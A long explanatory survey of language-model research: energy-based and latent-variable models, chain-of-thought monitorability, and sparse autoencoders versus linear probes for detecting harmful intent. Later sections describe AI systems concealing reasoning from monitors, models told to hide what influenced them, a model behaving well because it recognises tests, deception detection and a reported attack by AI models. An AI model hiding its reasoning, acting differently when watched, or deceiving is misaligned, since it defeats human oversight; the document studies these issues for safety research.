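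The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and it cites none of the classic work on energies by Hopfield, Hinton or LeCun. But Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for the optimum to four earlier works, two on control and two on fine-tuning language models. Marc Dymetman, who had worked with both Parshakova and Khalifa, was an author of both works on language models, as was Korbak.

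That group did know the older literature. Parshakova and colleagues built on LeCun's 2006 tutorial on energy-based learning, and Khalifa and colleagues cite both the tutorial and Hinton's 2002 paper on contrastive divergence. Korbak interned with Dymetman's group and writes in his thesis that half of its material originated there. So one line of influence runs from energy-based models to DPO, though the formula also reached DPO through robotics. Lochab and Zhang drew on the energy-based literature more directly, taking their training method from it.

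The original criticism of energy-based text models was correct, and none of this later work refutes it, because nobody has found an efficient way to sum over 10⁹⁴ sentences. DPO cancels the sum, Khalifa and colleagues train a next-token model to approximate the target, and Lochab and Zhang apply the energy to a single number. The change was that pretrained models became good enough to serve as the starting distribution, so the energy only had to correct text that was already fluent. The recorded complaints about the family mostly concern sampling and Z, which suggests that technical difficulty did more than reputation to keep researchers away.

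## Latent-variable models of text

Like an energy-based model, a latent-variable model represents more than the next word. It treats the whole sentence as shaped by something unobserved, such as a topic or a tone. From 2015, researchers tried to build such models of text with neural networks, but they repeatedly found that the network learned not to use the unobserved variable. Later work treated a written chain of reasoning as that variable. Some researchers now want the reasoning to stay inside the network instead of being written out, and the main objection is about safety.

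### The variational autoencoder

Let x be a sentence and z its latent variable, typically a list of a few dozen numbers. The model first draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is usually a set of independent bell curves centred on zero. A network called the decoder then writes the sentence with probability p(x|z). The probability of x is an average over every z that might have come up:

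p(x) = average of p(x|z) over z drawn from p(z).

For any given sentence, nearly every z is a poor fit, so random draws give a hopeless estimate. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced for images, gets round this with a second network, the encoder. It reads x and produces a distribution q(z|x) over the values of z that probably lie behind it. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to examine a model's activations, share part of the name but don't generate text.)

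Both networks train to raise the evidence lower bound:

L(x) = average of log p(x|z) over z drawn from q(z|x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term measures how well the decoder can rebuild the sentence from the encoder's z. The second, the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior, penalizes the information that z carries about x. Without that penalty, the encoder would give each sentence its own isolated point, and the points in between would not decode to meaningful sentences. A plain autoencoder trained without the penalty produced "horses the favorite any animal" from a point halfway between two real sentences.

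L is a lower bound because it also equals

L(x) = log p(x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ),

and a KL divergence is never negative. Here p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution that Bayes's rule gives for z once x is known. The closer the encoder comes to it, the tighter the bound.

### Why the decoder ignores the latent variable

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a VAE for sentences, with LSTMs as encoder and decoder. They hoped that z would hold properties of the whole sentence, such as style and topic, which a next-token model never represents separately. In nearly all their straightforward runs, the KL term fell to zero, a failure now called posterior collapse. The encoder produced the same distribution for every sentence, and the decoder made no use of z.

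A toy case shows why it happens. Suppose half the sentences in a collection are questions and half are statements, and z specifies which kind the decoder should write. Encoding this in z adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL term. A weak decoder, which picks each word without access to the others, might gain 0.2 in log-probability on each of ten words. The total gain of 2 exceeds 0.69, so using z improves the objective. A strong decoder conditions on the earlier words, so it can identify a question from an opening "why". If questions and statements never begin with the same word, z raises this decoder's log-probability by exactly log 2 on the first word and by nothing afterwards, which only offsets the increase in the KL term.

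The second formula for L shows that this holds generally. A decoder that can model the text perfectly without z already maximizes the average log p(x). If it ignores z, the true posterior equals the prior, so the encoder can match it trivially and the bound is exact. Using z could not raise the bound, and would lower it if the encoder were imperfect. Early image models avoided the problem because their decoders were weak and treated each pixel independently.

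Bowman and colleagues tried two remedies. One multiplied the KL term by a weight that started at zero and rose to one during training, so that information was free at first. The other weakened the decoder by hiding some of the earlier words from it. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of newspaper text, the VAE then had an average loss of 101 per sentence, with a KL term of 2, against 100 for an ordinary next-token model. When neither model could see any earlier words, the VAE won by 125 to 135 and its KL term rose to 15. The latent variable could clearly carry information, but it mattered only to a decoder too crippled for anyone to want. (The VAE's losses are upper limits, so the true figures may be slightly better.)

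Later attempts did better. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) attributes the collapse to the encoder lagging behind the decoder early in training. When the decoder begins to make some use of z, the encoder's q(z|x) does not yet match p(z|x). The training objective penalizes this mismatch, and the decoder can remove it by ignoring z again. To prevent this, the researchers updated the encoder many times before each decoder update, and continued this until the mutual information between z and the text (how much one reveals about the other) stopped rising.

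In *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) combined two older techniques. They pretrained the encoder as a plain autoencoder, then changed the training objective so that reducing any latent dimension's KL term below a set floor brought no benefit. The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank with a 32-dimensional latent variable. Lower perplexity is better.

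| Model | Perplexity | Dimensions in use |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token LSTM, no latent variable | 100.47 | none |
| Basic VAE | 101.39 | 0 |
| VAE with rising KL weight | 101.40 | 0 |
| VAE with extra encoder updates | 99.83 | 4 |
| VAE with pretrained encoder and KL floor | 96.17 | 32 |

The encoder that Li and colleagues trained was also useful for classifying sentiment. With 100 labelled reviews, a simple classifier using its z was correct 83.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the basic VAE. Their best language model had a worse value of L than the collapsed one, so L was a poor guide to model quality even though everyone was optimising it.

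### The move to large next-token models

VAEs were still popular at this point. *Generating Sentences from Disentangled Syntactic and Semantic Spaces* (2019) describes them as widely used for generating text. But specialists already had doubts. In *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) wrote that next-token networks modelled sentences so well that one needed "a very good reason" to add latent variables, which complicate both training and inference.

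The 2019 fix did not provide such a reason for most purposes. It lowered perplexity by about 4% on the Penn Treebank and 2.5% on a larger set of Yahoo answers, but required a second network and an extra round of training. Meanwhile, next-token models were improving just by getting larger. They were also starting to do what z was meant to do. To get cheerful text in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on human judgements, and users of later models could just ask for it.

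Reputation seems to have had little to do with this decline. Supporters of latent-variable models reported the discouraging results themselves, and Bowman and colleagues stated theirs in their abstract. The stronger pretrained models that revived reinforcement learning also hurt this family, because a stronger decoder needs z less.

### Chains of reasoning

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. In 2023 two groups treated the chain as a latent variable. If x is the question, z the chain and y the answer, then

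p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z), summed over all possible chains z.

Suppose there are only two chains. The model writes the first with probability 0.7, and it leads to the right answer with probability 0.2. It writes the second with probability 0.3, and that one leads to the right answer with probability 0.9. The total probability of the right answer is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41.

Given a correct answer, the probability that the second chain produced it is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The model seldom writes this chain, but it accounts for about two-thirds of the correct answers. Training should make it more common, and the posterior gives the credit each chain deserves. In practice the sum covers every possible text, so it is as intractable as a partition function.

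In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) drew approximate samples from the posterior with an algorithm called TRICE. It stores one chain of thought for each training question. The initial chain may come from a model that has seen the answer. At each step, TRICE generates a new chain for the question and, if the new chain reaches the right answer, replaces the stored one with it. Training then makes the stored chain more probable if it is correct.

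A refinement also uses the failed chains. If about 80% of fresh chains are currently succeeding, a new success gets a weight of only 0.2. When a fresh chain fails, the program reinforces the stored chain with a weight of 1 and makes the failed one less likely with a weight of 0.8. This reduces noise much as the baseline in REINFORCE does.

Phan and colleagues trained only a short prefix to the prompt and left the weights of Google's PaLM 2-M model unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 27 varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. STaR is a 2022 method that repeatedly trains a model on its own successful chains. Rejection sampling here means drawing several chains for each question and training on all the correct ones.

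| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no chains | 19.4 | 70.4 |
| Chains written by people | 58.6 | not reported |
| STaR | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9 | 64.6 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 72.8 |

Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE beats rejection sampling, but rejection sampling scored three points higher on GSM8K. TRICE maximises log p(y|x), whereas STaR in effect maximises p(y|x), as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer does. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so under STaR a question that the model solves 1% of the time has a fiftieth of the influence it would have if the model solved it half the time. STaR never found a valid chain for about 20% of the GSM8K training questions, while TRICE failed to find one for only about 1%.

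The network does badly on GSM8K without a chain (first row of the table), so it is a weak decoder for this purpose and needs its latent variable. This helps explain why posterior collapse did not ruin these models. Collapse did occur in an alternative that Phan and colleagues rejected, where the chains shrank until they were empty. When careful tuning prevented this, the helper model, which was given the answers, produced reasoning that led to a wrong answer and then substituted the right one.

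In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023), the second group, Hu, Jain and colleagues, trained a model to sample directly from the posterior. They used generative flow networks, a form of reinforcement learning that aims to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward instead of maximising reward. When the reward is the joint probability of the chain and answer, the target is the posterior. KL-penalised training has the same target if the reward is log p(y|x,z) and β is 1.

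The main test was addition and subtraction, using GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. Training used 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with answers but no working. On problems with four numbers, the new method was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 19.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 13.7% for PPO. On problems with five numbers, longer than any in training, the scores were 40.7%, 12.8% and 5.6%. At telling opinion from fact in film reviews, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning with 20 labelled examples (81.1% against 69.1%) but did slightly worse with 50.

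PPO's poor result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the reward came from GPT-J itself, which could not distinguish good reasoning chains from bad ones. PPO therefore found nonsense that scored highly. Policy gradients later worked very well at DeepSeek, which used checkable rewards. The latent-variable view explains what such training does to chains, but the algorithms that spread came from reinforcement learning.

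### Differences between the people giving feedback

RLHF scores answers on a single scale, which hides disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the reward model learns a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the short one. That gap represents a mild preference that hardly anybody holds, and a model heavily optimised for that reward gives short answers to everybody.

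*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) instead gives each person a latent variable z. An encoder reads a few of the person's past comparisons and infers a distribution over z, and the reward model scores an answer y to a prompt x as r(x, y, z). The probability that this person prefers answer A to answer B depends on r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z). Training maximises an evidence lower bound in which the model predicts the person's recorded choices instead of reconstructing a sentence.

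The latent variable has a clearer purpose here than in a sentence VAE. If two people see the same pair of answers and choose differently, nothing in the text can explain the difference, so z can help even a very strong reward model. The model may still learn to ignore z (posterior collapse) if the data contain few real disagreements. A risk specific to alignment is that a reward fitted to one person's approval could teach a model to flatter that person more precisely.

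### Reasoning in hidden states

When a model writes out a chain of thought, it computes a hidden state at each step, a list of often thousands of numbers, and uses it to choose one token. Only the token goes into the chain. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that removes this bottleneck by feeding the last hidden state directly back in as the next input. A hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to choose one too early. Coconut outperformed written chains of thought on some logic tasks that require a lot of search.

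Hidden reasoning has been difficult to get working more widely, partly because nobody can supply examples of correct hidden states. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI, a method from 2025, trains the model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. In *ReGuLaR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that earlier methods of this kind are often much less accurate than written chains. To address this, they return to the VAE and its evidence lower bound. They turn the written reasoning into images and use the encoded images as the prior, so that the KL term pulls each hidden state towards the content of the written steps. They report better accuracy than earlier hidden-state methods.

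A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, is a milder case. It still writes its reasoning in words but runs the same layers several times for each token. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times, so each token takes 192 layers of computation.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued that a model's written reasoning gives developers a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They admitted that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour, called the opportunity fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

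The argument depends on the fact that current networks can do only so much computation before producing a token. On a hard problem, a model therefore has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. If those results are vectors, the model can solve the problem without leaving anything legible. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, adds the commercial worry that hidden reasoning may be cheaper and more capable, so competition could push every company towards it. These critics fear that hidden reasoning will work, which is an unusual reason to discourage a method family and the opposite of the complaint that text VAEs didn't work well enough.

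The argument became public in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which they thought other companies would follow and extend. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI models came to attack Hugging Face that July.

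Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so it would still need to write out much of its reasoning. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to such changes in architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping is the cause, and thinks stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes.

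Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested the architectural explanation in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They gave Ouro models questions with a hint, which was the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and told the models not to reveal what had influenced them. Their score is roughly the share of hint-driven answers in which the written chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight in the smaller model, the score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. It hardly changed on five of the eight tasks, and looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models were far smaller than Astra, so the experiment can't settle what happened there, but it suggests that extra loops can reduce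 monitorability when a model has reason to hide something.

Pachocki's own explanation has since gained support. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written chain when their base model has lower perplexity, and also after some architectural changes. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. This looks much like posterior collapse, with the chain in place of z. A network that can reach the answer without its latent variable depends less on it, whether or not the architecture changes.

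Another criticism is that written chains reveal less than they seem to. The pasted answers in Phan and colleagues' experiment are an early example of conclusions that the accompanying reasoning did not produce. If chains often mislead, less is lost by giving them up. But a monitor that catches some misbehaviour is still worth having, and vectors are harder to read than misleading prose.

OpenAI says it limits looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible and is investing in real-time monitoring of chains of thought. draganover notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing what should come after such monitoring. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate hidden reasoning into text if written chains of thought disappear. Academic work on hidden-state methods has continued despite concerns about legibility,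 and until recently the methods' poor accuracy probably did more than any safety norm to keep them out of products.

It may also be possible to train chains of thought to be more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a chain for its mutual information with the model's output. He and colleagues tracked the same kind of quantity in 2019 to check that a VAE was using z. The training stage made monitoring easier in all three models whose chains the researchers had deliberately degraded. A chain can predict an answer well and still leave out part of the reason for it, so this training addresses the problem of an ignored latent variable more directly than it addresses deception.

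## Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

If models write down less of their reasoning, developers can try to read the numbers inside the network instead. Each layer produces a list of these numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen property in the activations, such as a user's harmful intent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features without labels and represents each list as a combination of a few features. Around 2020 probes had the poorer reputation, and in 2023 and 2024 SAEs became the favourite tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. By 2025 some of the researchers who had popularised SAEs were getting better results from probes.

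### From photographs to language models

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published a method for representing a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary. Training balanced matching the patch against keeping most of the weights at or near zero. The patterns learned from natural scenes were mostly short edges at particular places and angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Edges had not been built into the method, so the result suggested that looking for a sparse description could uncover the real parts of a signal.

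Their program had to solve a small optimisation problem for every patch. An autoencoder avoids this by training a network to compute the weights in one pass. In 2006 Ranzato and Chopra, who later built MIXER, trained a sparse autoencoder on images with LeCun and Christopher Poultney. They described it as an energy-based model. Ten years later Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. They found that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" was roughly a sum of directions for its separate meanings.

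Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were already an old method when two teams applied them to the activations of language models in 2023, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga less accurately credits the two teams with inventing SAEs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers wanted such a method because single neurons were hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction across many neurons. A space of 3,584 dimensions can fit only 3,584 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit vastly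 more that are nearly at right angles. An SAE is meant to recover the directions that store concepts.

It starts with an activation x, which in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B is a list of 3,584 numbers. An encoder turns x into a much longer list f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b).

W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This list is the wide hidden layer, and some of Google DeepMind's SAEs have about 131,000 entries in it. Each entry fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features:

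x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, with its length fixed at 1, and c is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, so wide a layer could copy the activation perfectly using features that mean nothing.

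Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third. The penalty is 7λ with two features and 5λ with one, so training favours the single feature.

This preference can also lead an SAE to merge concepts that the model represents separately. If the model represents "red" and "square" as orthogonal directions, one unit of each adds 2λ to the SAE's loss, while a combined "red square" feature adds only about 1.41λ. A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature does not activate where a more specific one covers the case. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "snake" because there is already a feature for snakes.

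The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ = 1, the best strength for the single feature above is 4.5 instead of 5, because the reduction in penalty is larger than the small reconstruction error. Later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength.

The features don't come with names, so to interpret one, a researcher collects the passages on which it is strongest and asks a person or a language model what they have in common. Another model can then use the description to predict the feature's strength on new passages. The researcher can also strengthen the feature and observe how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this publicly in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude mentioned the bridge in nearly every conversation.

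### The hope of a full inventory

Bricken's team began with a tiny model that had 512 neurons. The median neuron scored 0 on an interpretability scale that ran to 14. The SAE split the neurons' activity into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI extracted 16 million from GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Making it took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B.

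Many people hoped this would lead to what Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, calls "enumerative safety". With a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, a developer could check whether anything like deception was active when the model gave a reassuring answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, written for a general audience, describes the wider ambition of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and then redesigning them.

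An inventory of a model's concepts has to be nearly complete, because a missing concept might be the dangerous one. SAEs are far from complete, and agarriga estimates that they still explain only about 80% of the variance in a model's activations. The unexplained part contains some concepts too, since larger SAEs find new ones in what smaller SAEs leave out.

It was also hard to tell whether SAEs were improving, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare them with. Researchers tracked reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity and the average score for how well people or models could describe the features. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) use a hypothetical SAE to show how misleading this average can be. About 3% of its features do all the reconstruction and mean nothing, while each of the others detects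 one particular pair of words. The average is excellent because nearly every feature is easy to describe, but the SAE explains nothing about the model. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

### Probes lose their standing and get it back

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

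p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed probes for deep networks in 2016, and language researchers soon used them to test whether models had learned grammar. If a probe could predict a word's part of speech from the model's activation for that word, researchers tended to conclude that the model represented parts of speech.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang objected that the probe might have learned the task by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A model can't represent labels invented after its training, so a probe that does well on them must be memorising. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, for example, would do only five points better on the real task, so its 97% would be weak evidence about the model.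 Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes memorised much less than probes with a hidden layer and were almost as accurate on the real task, so the criticism applied least to the simplest probes.

Yonatan Belinkov's 2021 survey, *Probing Classifiers*, discussed a limitation that applies to any probe, which is that a property may be readable from a model's activations even though the model doesn't use it. To find out whether the model uses the property, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

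Both objections concern what a probe reveals about the model, which hardly matters for monitoring. A monitor for harmful requests has to sort requests correctly, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe has found. A probe also adds little computation. On Gemma 2 9B it needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly nine billion. Marks says that a probe used only for classification shouldn't count as an interpretability method. Probes returned because people wanted them for monitoring, and Belinkov's objection still holds for anyone who uses them to explain a model.

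A probe that has learned an accidental feature of its training examples will fail on examples that lack it. This remained a practical worry because people who misuse models keep inventing new kinds of prompt. Researchers thought SAEs might work better on these new prompts.

### The harmful-intent test

Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and their colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on SAEs for much of 2024. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually achieve their more ambitious goals, they should already be useful for a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability. In March 2025 the team published informal notes on their attempt to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B.

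The training data mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones. The team added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmless prompts that looked harmful. Labels depended on what the user wanted, not on whether the model complied. The team trained probes on 4,046 of these prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different collections. The test prompts used jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that had not appeared in training.

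An ordinary linear probe could use all 3,584 numbers in the activation, while a sparse probe was limited to between one and about fifty SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts because it could fit them more closely. They thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because using only a handful of meaningful features would make it less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

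They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the linear probe's results and the drop in performance when the probe used the SAE's reconstruction of the activation instead of the activation itself.

| | Training prompts | Held-out familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
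|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop with original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop with SAE fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature did worse, although the best one came close in some cases. With five or more features, sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The drops in the table suggest that one reason is the information the SAE discards, which makes almost no difference on familiar prompts but matters much more on unfamiliar ones.

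The comparison was careful. The team suspected that their SAEs had seen too little conversation, so they fine-tuned them on conversational data, which helped but didn't close the gap. The test even favoured the linear probe in one respect. The researchers noticed early on, while looking through SAE features, that one for question marks separated the classes very well because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and transferred less well.

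Other groups were reaching similar conclusions. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with linear probes on many datasets and found that the SAE probes seldom did better. They did so mainly when the labels were badly corrupted, and perhaps when data were scarce. Apollo Research also found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. Its linear probe caught at least 95% of deceptive answers in its tests and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, though Apollo didn't consider this a robust defence. SAEs had also disappointed when used to steer models and to make them forget dangerous knowledge.

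The DeepMind team decided to put less effort into SAEs. They turned to comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. They didn't call SAEs useless, and they thought a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, had made substantial progress on absorption and merged concepts.

### Marks's objection

In an exchange with the team that he later copied into the comments, Marks argued that the experiment had not tested the claim made for SAEs, which is that they break activations into crisp, understandable concepts with nothing left out. He thought even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that transfer better. In his view, the team had tested a different idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he had never seen a strong argument for it.

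He would accept a test in which a person uses their understanding of the features. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, trained on data in which profession and gender always go together. Nobody can use labels to separate the two, because the data contain no counterexamples, but someone can read the feature descriptions and delete the features about gender.

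The team partly agreed with Marks, admitting in their notes that they had become "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should win. But one of them replied to him that the probing result was only part of the case against SAEs. Several other applications had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many flaws, and the few successes looked contrived. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find a use for them. He also thought that detecting harmful intent was a fair test of a tool that people defended as practical.

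Marks is right about the single experiment. Suppose a good SAE would fail such a test 60% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time. One failure would then lower a researcher's probability that SAEs are good from 0.5 to only 0.4. Four independent failures would lower it to about 0.16, so the team's cumulative argument is much stronger. However, the failures weren't fully independent, because Kantamneni's study and the steering study both relied mainly on Gemma Scope. A defect in that collection could have affected all of them.

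Marks also pointed out that when a plain classifier or a text search solves a problem, this can count against interpretability in general, because the problem needed no insight into the model's workings. This happened with his biography example, where deleting gendered words from the text worked well. He concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects cases where no such shortcut exists. Another commenter doubted that these cases would arise in practice if developers put as much work into collecting data as they would into interpretability.

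### The uses that survived

SAEs have worked best when researchers don't know what they are looking for. The question-mark feature is a small example. In another, researchers studying hallucination stumbled on features that were active when a model recognised the name of a person or thing. Strengthening or weakening these features could make the model invent facts about people it didn't recognise, or say that it didn't know the answer to easy questions. Researchers could hardly have discovered this with a probe, because they would have had to think of the property first and label examples of it.

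SAEs also helped blinded teams identify the hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, although searching the training data by meaning also worked well in that exercise. Researchers have also used SAE features to trace behaviour back to training examples, which is more often done with influence functions. In all of these uses, researchers get a hypothesis from the SAE and check it with another method. One reply to Marks compared SAEs to clustering, an ordinary way of finding groups in data that doesn't have to find the "true" ones. Marks agreed and said he had been treating SAEs that way all along.

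### The change of priorities at DeepMind

In December 2025 the same team went beyond its criticism of SAEs and gave up the broader aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and measuring progress on a "proxy task" that stands in for the eventual goal and can be tested on today's models. The team wrote that for the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, it had improved reconstruction scores without knowing how much the improvements mattered, and had learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of activations.

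The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers made a steering vector by taking the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. It may also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, which could have caused part of the rise, but the DeepMind team doubted this.

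Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, reported the same pattern in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said SAEs were "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations, but they did worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. There are exceptions, such as one study in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though not on English text alone.

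One reader objected that asking for a practical payoff within ten years would have ruled out Newton and Darwin, who couldn't have said in advance what their theories were for. The team conceded that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already did. Both sides accept the experimental results and disagree about what to pursue, which is the kind of disagreement Lichtenstein describes.

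### Neurons again, and Anthropic's change of priorities

In 2026 several researchers questioned the reason for building SAEs. Cammarata, who had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks he and others misread it. He retrained the image model whose late-layer neurons had looked incoherent, using the same data and ordinary improvements to the architecture, and found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. From a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. If he is right, there is much less for an SAE to untangle.

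His figures depend on what counts as one job, as he admits, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that his work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks about buying Goodfire or working with it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some support from elsewhere. It looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what sets it off, and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is compatible with the older finding that a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, because it may do its different jobs at different times.

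Neurons have the practical advantage of not requiring a trained dictionary. In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples, as SAE features had at DeepMind.

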